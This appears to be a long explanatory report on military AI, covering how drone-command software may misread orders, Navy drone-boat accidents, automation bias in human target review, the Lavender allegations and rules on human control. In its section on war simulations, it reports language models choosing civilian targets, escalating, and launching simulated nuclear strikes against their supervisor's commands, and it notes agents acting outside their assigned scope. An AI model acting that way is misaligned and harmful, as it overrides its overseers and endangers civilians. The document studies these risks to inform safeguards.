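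An order to a military AI system passes through several translations. If there are four, and each preserves the meaning 99% of the time, about four orders in 100 will still be altered. The vehicles may also do something nobody approved if the software adjusts the plan. The software could reasonably change a route without approval, but it should require new approval before changing the target, the area or the time.

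### Where the meaning gets lost

Engine noise can cause speech recognition software to transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" or miss the "not" in "do not engage". If the software gets 98% of words right, a 20-word order has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one wrong word. Most of these errors are harmless, such as "a" for "the", so a buyer should ask for the error rate on numbers, directions and negatives.

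An order can be ambiguous even when every word is heard correctly. "Hit" usually means attack, but "hit the next waypoint" means fly to it. An officer looking at one truck may call it "the vehicle", but if the drone's camera shows three, the phrase doesn't identify which one the officer means.

Orders leave some of their meaning unstated. A crew told to destroy a truck would normally know not to follow it into a crowded market, but a program may apply that limit only if someone has stated it, in the order or beforehand. A program can also use outdated context. If an officer discussed one bridge in the morning and another just before giving the order, a model that keeps the whole conversation in memory may match "the bridge" to the wrong one.

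Finally, an officer may cancel an order without the drone receiving the cancellation. Reuters (2026) found from internal Navy documents that an outage of the satellite network Starlink in August 2025 disrupted communications with two dozen US Navy drone boats off California for almost an hour. A command to stop might not have reached them during that time. An attack order can also wait in a queue during an outage and arrive after the situation has changed. Each order therefore needs a number, the time it was sent, and an expiry time after which the vehicle ignores it.

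### The Pentagon's drone-command contest

In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a $100 million contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) wants an "orchestrator" that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text and touch, into "machine execution". Each round is harder than the last, and companies that fail one drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, said that people should command drones "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

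The contest was supposed to take six months but had not finished by 19 November. The Pentagon said that day that it would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). There are no official figures yet on how often any entry misreads an order.

The software may soon have a large customer. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to adopt autonomous systems faster, should lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for that command.

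Neither DIU's announcement nor the November statement names a company, so information about the entrants comes from press reports that rely mostly on anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg also named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors, but Reuters could not verify this. Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

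DIU's announcement does not mention language models. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. This restriction is meaningful if the order already identifies one target. But if an officer says "the vehicle" and there are three, a translator that outputs a single set of coordinates has chosen the target. The restriction therefore works only if the software stops when an order is incomplete. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual leaves out generative AI and has no rules for checking whether the software does this.

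Russian developers describe a similar system with two safeguards, according to a report from the state agency TASS relayed by the Russian technology news site CNews (2026). Their software checks whether the vehicles can carry out a spoken or typed order, divides the mission among them, and waits for the operator to confirm it by hand. If the software misunderstood which truck to hit, the first check would not catch the error, because the drone would be able to hit either one.

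### What simulations of war have measured

Most of the published experiments described here instead had models decide what to do in a war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which language models played the governments and chose actions over several turns. All three models targeted some civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, and the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

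These percentages measure how often models choose civilian targets, not how often they misread orders. A model could turn every order into perfect coordinates and still choose a power station when asked to pick a target itself, while a model that never chooses a civilian target could still confuse north with south. The benchmark is relevant to interpreting orders when an order has a gap, because a model that fills the gap is making its own choice. Even then, the percentages can't be applied to military systems, because Drinkall tested general-purpose models (the third was OpenAI's GPT-4o) that companies have since replaced, and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

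*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. All five escalated at the start, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. These models are now old, and a model may behave differently in a text game than when it controls real equipment.

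The 2025 result matters here because a model may interpret an order correctly and still not follow it, so having it repeat the order back would not reveal the problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their assigned scope. A program separate from the model should therefore compare every outgoing command with the order the officer confirmed, and block any that goes beyond it.

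### The drone boats off California

In three US Navy tests in 2025, commands to unarmed boats went wrong. As far as is publicly known, no language model interpreted the commands. Nobody died, but the same faults in an armed boat could kill people on a nearby fishing vessel.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone sped up, passed the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson told reporters that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a person but gives no source.

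Manson's *Project Maven* gives the fullest explanation, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the drone boat's autonomous mode. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. If the tow rope was shorter than that, the boat could not keep that distance however it moved, which might explain why it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. The captain had no way to take control. After he fell in, the drone boat turned back and moved towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his own boat between them.

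Someone with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software. The evidence for the wrong command is good, since the Navy's statement and the book agree on it, but the claim of a separate software fault rests mainly on that anonymous source. Even without such a fault, a design that lets one stray message unlock a boat under tow is defective. The Navy's remedies addressed this defect with a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of each boat's current mode.

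In July, a boat made by Saronic stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The evidence suggests that the stalled boat had a software fault. Reuters' source also blamed human error, but no published account identifies a wrong command or explains why the second boat failed to avoid the first. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of either accident. It has paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said the operator who sent the June message did not work for the company, and that it stands behind its software's safety.

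In May, boats running software from Anduril rejected their inputs and stopped in the water during a launch of 30 drone boats, according to the Law in Action blog's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Crews were still towing the boats to shore at nine the next morning. Rejecting a bad command is usually right, but a stopped boat can endanger others, as the July collision showed. A system that pauses for an operator's clarification should first move its vehicles somewhere safe.

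### "Hit the vehicle north of the bridge"

A structured order is a form that an officer must complete before an attack can begin. For example, an officer might tell a group of drones to "hit the vehicle north of the bridge". A language model copies what it can from this order into the form's five fields. Ordinary code then checks that each field has exactly one meaning, and stops if any field does not.

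| Field | What the officer said | Why the system stops | What the officer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "the vehicle" | The camera shows three vehicles | The launcher, which the officer touches on the map |
| Area | "north of the bridge" | The map has two bridges, and "north" has no limit | Up to 400 metres north of the road bridge |
| Time | Nothing | The order would never expire | Until 14:20 |
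| Limits | Nothing | The drones carry eight missiles | One missile, after a person has checked the live picture |
| Cancellation | Nothing | The drones would carry on after losing the link | On command, or after 30 seconds without a signal |

Ordinary code should check the form, because a language model may fill a gap with a plausible guess, such as the nearest vehicle. The form should also show which of the officer's words each entry came from. If the target field contains "launcher" but the officer said only "vehicle", the code can flag what the model added.

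Some limits look complete, but the software cannot apply them. A drone can count missiles and measure 400 metres, but "avoid civilians" requires a judgement that no simple monitor can make. The form should reject such an entry or assign it to a named person, as in the fourth row.

The system then reads the order back: "One missile at the marked launcher, 310 metres north of the road bridge, before 14:20, after a check of the live picture. Cancel on command or after 30 seconds without signal." It should build this sentence from the commands it is about to send, because repeating the officer's own words would sound right even if the commands contained the wrong coordinates. Fixed code should generate the sentence, since a language model might word it in a way that hides a discrepancy.

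A map helps the officer notice errors that are hard to hear. The officer may miss "310" in place of "130", but is more likely to notice a marker on the wrong side of the river. The marker should follow the vehicle and show how old the drone's picture is, because the launcher may leave and a bus may park in its place. If the drone loses track of the launcher, the officer has to mark it again. Neither the map nor the read-back helps if the officer picked the wrong vehicle to begin with.

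### What the questions cost

Suppose the officer needs 40 seconds to answer the questions and 20 to check the read-back. A launcher driving at 40 km/h travels about 670 metres in that minute, so it may leave the permitted area before the drones can fire. If it then launches its rockets, the delay may also lead to deaths.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Staff can set the expiry time, the number of missiles and the rule for a lost link before the mission, so the officer only has to mark the target and confirm. The read-back must still include these defaults, in case one is left over from an earlier mission. A minute's delay is also easier to justify when one order directs 40 drones, because a mistake would affect all of them.

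Orders to stop should take effect at once, without questions or a read-back, because a mistaken stop usually means missing a target, while a mistaken attack can kill civilians. An air-defence crew with less than a minute before a missile arrives has no time to fill in a form, so it needs orders that officers prepared and checked beforehand.

The Pentagon's contest may push companies to build software that guesses what an unclear order means instead of asking. Its evaluators consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, and guessing reduces it more than asking does. Evaluators could correct for this by including incomplete and contradictory orders in the tests, recorded over engine noise. They should count how many of these the software carries out without asking, and how many clear orders it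 needlessly questions. By the rule of three, a company that claims its software misreads fewer than one order in 1,000 would have to show it getting about 3,000 in a row right.

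## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Programs that recommend targets are sometimes wrong, and armed forces rely on officers to catch the mistakes. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testers can measure how well officers catch mistakes, as they would test any other safeguard.

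To judge how well human reviewers catch machine errors, evaluators need to know what share of wrong recommendations the reviewers reject and what share of correct ones. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all 100 errors but makes the program useless. A reviewer who rejects 60 of the wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 correct ones approves 895 targets. Of those, 40, or about 4.5%, are wrong.

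Automation bias makes human reviewers less likely to catch machine errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An error of omission may have occurred before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag old records.

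The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement. The crew of the Vincennes did something similar when they disregarded correct altitude data. Aversion can kill civilians too, for example if an officer dismisses a program's warning that a building is a school.

### Two experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by shape. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random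 whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners tend to distrust AI, while people who know a little tend to trust it too much.

However, these percentages include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has no reason to reject advice.

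In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the comparison group. The AI was wrong in about half of these trials. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

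The same study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals do not fit this:

```
236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 519 trials
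trials in the published table:                      516
```

The table therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The automation bias result is more reliable. Cadets scored 77% during practice and the public 52%, so the cadets probably had more correct answers to lose by following bad advice, yet they followed it less often.

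Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. For the young members of the public, this information made almost no difference. The cadets may have learned such caution in training, but West Point's selection of students or the timing of the tests could also explain the difference, since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

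### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which group it showed. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

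| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's humanlike appearance mattered little. Online participants still changed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine showed a different answer in a text box, a setup closer to what a targeting officer sees. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so people may resist bad advice more when following it would mean killing someone.

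### How far the results apply to combat

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedure. It mainly tested memory, and participants had no way to check whether the robot was right. A reviewer in a targeting cell can check other sources, so they should do better than these participants.

The cadets are the closest to real reviewers, but they were answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no enemy fire and no commander waiting for a decision. The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

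All three experiments may understate automation bias because their advice was wrong about half the time, while a working system might be wrong once in 50 recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its errors, though the improvement may still be worthwhile. For example, if a program's errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 10% of them instead of 60%, the number of wrong targets they approve still falls from 40 to nine.

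People may also trust a machine on some questions but not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A reviewer who shares this distrust might still accept a program's misidentification of a truck as a launcher.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of careless review concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. His sources were unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised their claims but could not verify them. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

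According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

If both numbers are right, and the 10% applies to the whole list, the arithmetic is:

```
people wrongly marked:        37,000 × 0.10    =  3,700
review at 20 seconds each:    37,000 × 20 s    ≈    206 hours
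review at 10 minutes each:    37,000 × 10 min  ≈  6,170 hours
```

Twenty people working eight hours a day could finish the 20-second checks in less than two days, but ten-minute checks would take them more than five weeks. The figure of 3,700 does not show how many of these people the army attacked. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them but leave every man the program had mistaken for a militant.

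The 10% figure is uncertain. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90% were accurate. That result depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same intelligence as the program, they would have recorded some of its mistakes as correct. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

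The Israeli military denies much of this account. In a statement to The Guardian that appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, but did not say how long analysts actually spent doing so.

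In June 2024, the Israeli military published a page responding to media claims that Lavender and another tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), select targets autonomously (IDF, 2024). Abraham's sources said that people approved the targets, but that some of these people acted only as a "rubber stamp".

Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also consider the claim about seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect" and think that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. However, The Jerusalem Post describes a debate among senior Israeli officers over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The figures remain disputed, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully check them without access to the military's systems.

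If commanders knew that 10% of the names were wrong and accepted it, better reviewers alone would not have solved the problem. The commanders would also have had to tolerate fewer errors.

### When three reviews amount to one

An armed force may try to make up for imperfect reviewers by adding more. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given wrong target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same wrong record, they may approve nearly every wrong target that comes from it, a common-cause failure like the one at Minab.

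Most sets of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 wrong targets come from errors in a shared record, which nobody who relies on it can detect, and that reviewers' mistakes on the other 950 are independent:

```
wrong targets approved, out of 1,000
three reviewers, same record:          50 + 950 × 0.1³  ≈ 51
four reviewers, same record:           50 + 950 × 0.1⁴  ≈ 50
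three reviewers, one of whom also
  has separate evidence:         50 × 0.1 + 950 × 0.1³  ≈  6
```

Giving one of the three reviewers a separate source of evidence removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining errors, whereas adding a fourth reviewer makes almost no difference. The calculation assumes that the reviewer with separate evidence catches 90% of the errors in the record.

Reviewers can also make each other less careful. An officer who sees two earlier approvals may take them as evidence, even if both colleagues only glanced at the target. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who kept their answer after a robot agreed became about 16% more confident on average, even though the robot agreed at random. Software should therefore hide earlier decisions until each reviewer has made their own.

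A force can measure how independent two reviewers are by testing both on the same 200 known errors. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, about two errors should get past both. If 16 get past both, the second reviewer catches only four of the 20 errors the first missed.

### Minutes per target

The time available for each target follows from the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of targets:

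```
minutes per review = reviewers × hours × 60 / (targets × reviews per target)
```

Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza between 7 October and 14 December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is about 324 a day. The table sets this beside the roughly 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day. The number of reviewers is an assumption, and each works eight hours a day:

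| Targets a day | Reviewers | One review per target | Three separate reviews per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 48 minutes | 16 minutes |

The targeting cell that used Maven in American exercises had roughly twenty people. Members of such a cell also have other work, so they would have less time for review than the table shows.

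Some targets also need much more time than others. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to homes or schools and need an hour each, they take up 100 of the 160 hours that 20 reviewers have. The other 900 then get four minutes each.

Time pressure is greatest when the person reviewing targets is also fighting. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. This is plausible, but the article does not measure how often it would happen.

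### What improves review

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch machine errors is to give them independent sources to check against. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with a program's output and verify it independently. Romeo and Conti also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demand too much mental effort. Telling an officer why the program flagged a truck may therefore help less than showing the officer a recent picture that the program did not use.

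The findings on critical engagement also indirectly support a duty to look for contrary evidence, as the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did, though none of the three experiments asked participants to look for reasons the advice might be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see an AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. Making people commit to an answer first is not enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants did so and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

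Supervisors can test how often reviewers catch machine errors by planting known mistakes among the recommendations. For example, they might add 50 in a month, such as schools labeled as military sites. If reviewers catch 45, the measured rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. Planting too many errors would make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the measured rate. Every planted target also needs a lock that keeps it from being sent to a weapon, even if all the reviewers approve it.

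The experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they show that planting errors can measure automation bias. They did not test whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert afterwards. Lyell and Coiera found that people relied less blindly on automation whose accuracy varied, which gives some reason to expect that it does.

None of the three experiments tested whether it helps to make reviewers record their reasons, so the case for doing so rests on argument. An officer who has to name the newest piece of evidence and its date may notice that it is seven years old. If "target is male" is the only reason in hundreds of files, a supervisor can see that nobody is checking much else. Reviewers in a hurry may paste the same sentence into every file, but software can easily detect that.

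The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is mixed. People in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but these rounds had shorter time limits and more obscured pictures, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot. More time probably helps only when reviewers have more information to check.

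Reviewers need the freedom to refuse a machine's advice, but that freedom does not guarantee good decisions. Participants in all three experiments could reject the advice without penalty, and many still followed it when it was wrong. A real reviewer may face more pressure. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". None of the experiments measured what happens when refusing is penalized.

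A force could test whether reviewers catch machine errors by planting errors in the targets they review, on both quiet and busy days. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 on quiet days but only 25 of 50 on busy days, the commander needs to add reviewers or approve fewer targets.

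## How much human control to require

Officers miss some of a program's errors, and how many depends on the evidence, training and time they have. A rule that a person must approve every attack therefore protects civilians only as well as that person can check the target. Governments can still require approval, set a looser rule, or ban some weapons. In 2026 these choices came up in American courts, in Congress and at a UN conference in Geneva.

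### Four kinds of rule

A government can require a person to approve every attack. It can instead let a weapon attack while a person watches and can stop it, let it attack alone within limits that a commander set beforehand, or ban the weapon.

| Rule | Errors it can prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | A wrong label that a person can recognise, such as "launcher" on a bus | Old records that the reviewer also relies on; coordinates that change after approval; the reviewer's own mistakes |
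| Supervision with power to stop | Repeats of an error, once the supervisor notices it | The first wrong attack, and any that come faster than the supervisor can react |
| Limits set beforehand | Attacks outside the permitted area, time, target type or number of shots, whatever their cause | Wrong attacks inside the limits, and limits that somebody entered incorrectly |
| A ban | Every error of the banned weapon, including ones nobody foresaw | Errors of the weapons that troops use instead, and attacks by forces that ignore the ban |

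Approval and supervision differ most when the officer does nothing. Suppose one officer oversees 12 drones, and each finds a possible target every six minutes on average, so a new one comes up every 30 seconds. The officer needs 20 seconds to check each target. If the targets turn up at random, there is about a 49% chance that the next one appears before the officer has finished. The new target has to wait under an approval rule, but under supervision a drone may attack it before anyone has looked.

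Limits don't need anyone's attention during the attack, but they depend on what the commander knew when setting them. A street that was empty at 14:00 may hold a funeral procession at 14:20. A ban avoids this problem but is hard to check from outside, because a drone that needs human permission to attack can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Most serious proposals combine several of these rules.

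### The case for more control

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns that this uncertainty makes it hard to follow the rules that protect civilians.

The rule on proportionality requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a district for three hours to attack any rocket launcher it finds. It may find one in an empty field or beside a depot full of workers. The commander cannot weigh the harm to the workers at launch, because nobody knows yet that they will be there, and nobody weighs it later either.

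A commander who sends the same drone over an uninhabited valley for ten minutes does know enough to make the judgement. The ICRC accepts much of this reply. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has recommended limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and ensuring that a person can step in. It does not ask for a person to approve every attack by every weapon.

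Human Rights Watch's case concerns the ability to read people's intentions. In 2012 it gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier may understand the scene, while a machine may detect only two armed figures and a third person charging. Soldiers also misread such scenes, and have mistaken Afghan girls with sickles for gunmen. However, nobody appears to have published a test in which a program did better with the same video.

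Weapons that target people are therefore the strongest candidates for a ban, especially where civilians far outnumber fighters. One objection is that the ban would also cover an automatic gun guarding a fenced border strip that no civilian can enter. But that gun stays in one place and can be connected by cable to a guard post, so it would be easy to have a person approve its fire.

The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons. A treaty could reduce the number of factories and exporters that criminals can buy from, even though criminals will not obey it. This argument is weaker for small drones that run copied software, because their builders may not need an arms factory.

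### The case for less control

Missile defence is the clearest case in which approval takes too long. A ship's radar may first detect a missile flying just above the sea when it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would hit the ship 90 seconds later. If eight arrive together and an officer takes 20 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 160 seconds. Crews can instead let the system fire by itself while they watch.

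This is a good reason to allow supervision for a ship or base under missile attack. It doesn't apply to a drone hunting vehicles in a town, where the attacker usually chooses when to strike. In 2003, Patriot batteries classified two friendly jets as missiles, so even in missile defence, crews need to restrict automatic fire near friendly or civilian air traffic.

An approval rule also lets an enemy block new attacks by jamming a drone's radio link. Even if the drone may finish an attack that a person has already approved, it can't attack targets that appear after the link fails. Near a front line, missing those targets may be serious, and the risk to civilians may be low enough for tight limits on the drone to replace approval. In a town, where the risk to civilians is higher, the force should accept missing them.

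The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The argument from rivals' progress sets no limit on how much human control to remove. If each side removes human control because the other might, both end up with faster weapons and neither gains time to respond.

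Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's 2018 study, begins his argument with human misidentification, which caused about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If machines come to misidentify fewer people than soldiers do, a rule that keeps soldiers in charge of identification could lead to more civilian deaths.

This is a strong argument against letting people choose targets unaided, but it counts for much less against giving them a veto. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets and two are wrong. A careless reviewer rejects one of the two, along with ten of the 98 correct ones:

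```
program alone:          100 attacks, 2 wrong
program plus reviewer:   89 attacks, 1 wrong
```

Although the reviewer makes many mistakes, fewer civilians are attacked, because a person who can only refuse targets cannot add a wrong one. The review also results in ten missed targets and some delay. A veto can still do harm indirectly if engineers or commanders take less care because they expect the reviewer to catch every mistake. Lewis himself wants people involved throughout targeting.

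On these arguments, human supervision is enough for missile defence, but a weapon that searches for targets near civilians should need human approval. Limits on where and how long the weapon can operate are worth having in both cases.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Exercising that judgment can mean deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate". This vagueness lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city, but it also makes it hard for an inspector to show that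 any particular weapon breaks the rule.

Other parts are more specific:

- Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.
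- A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not choose new targets for itself.

An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

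This review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, for weapons that use only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment, or for supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and target only objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review. The defensive exception covers the case where the argument for speed is strongest. The waiver is more worrying, because war is when commanders will call a need urgent and when testers have the least time.

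The directive is a department policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. His memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the department to adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The deadline was 3 September. The press does not appear to have reported a finished revision, but one may have been made without an announcement, as happened when the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026. A buyer should therefore confirm which version applies before signing a contract.

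### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for all lawful uses.

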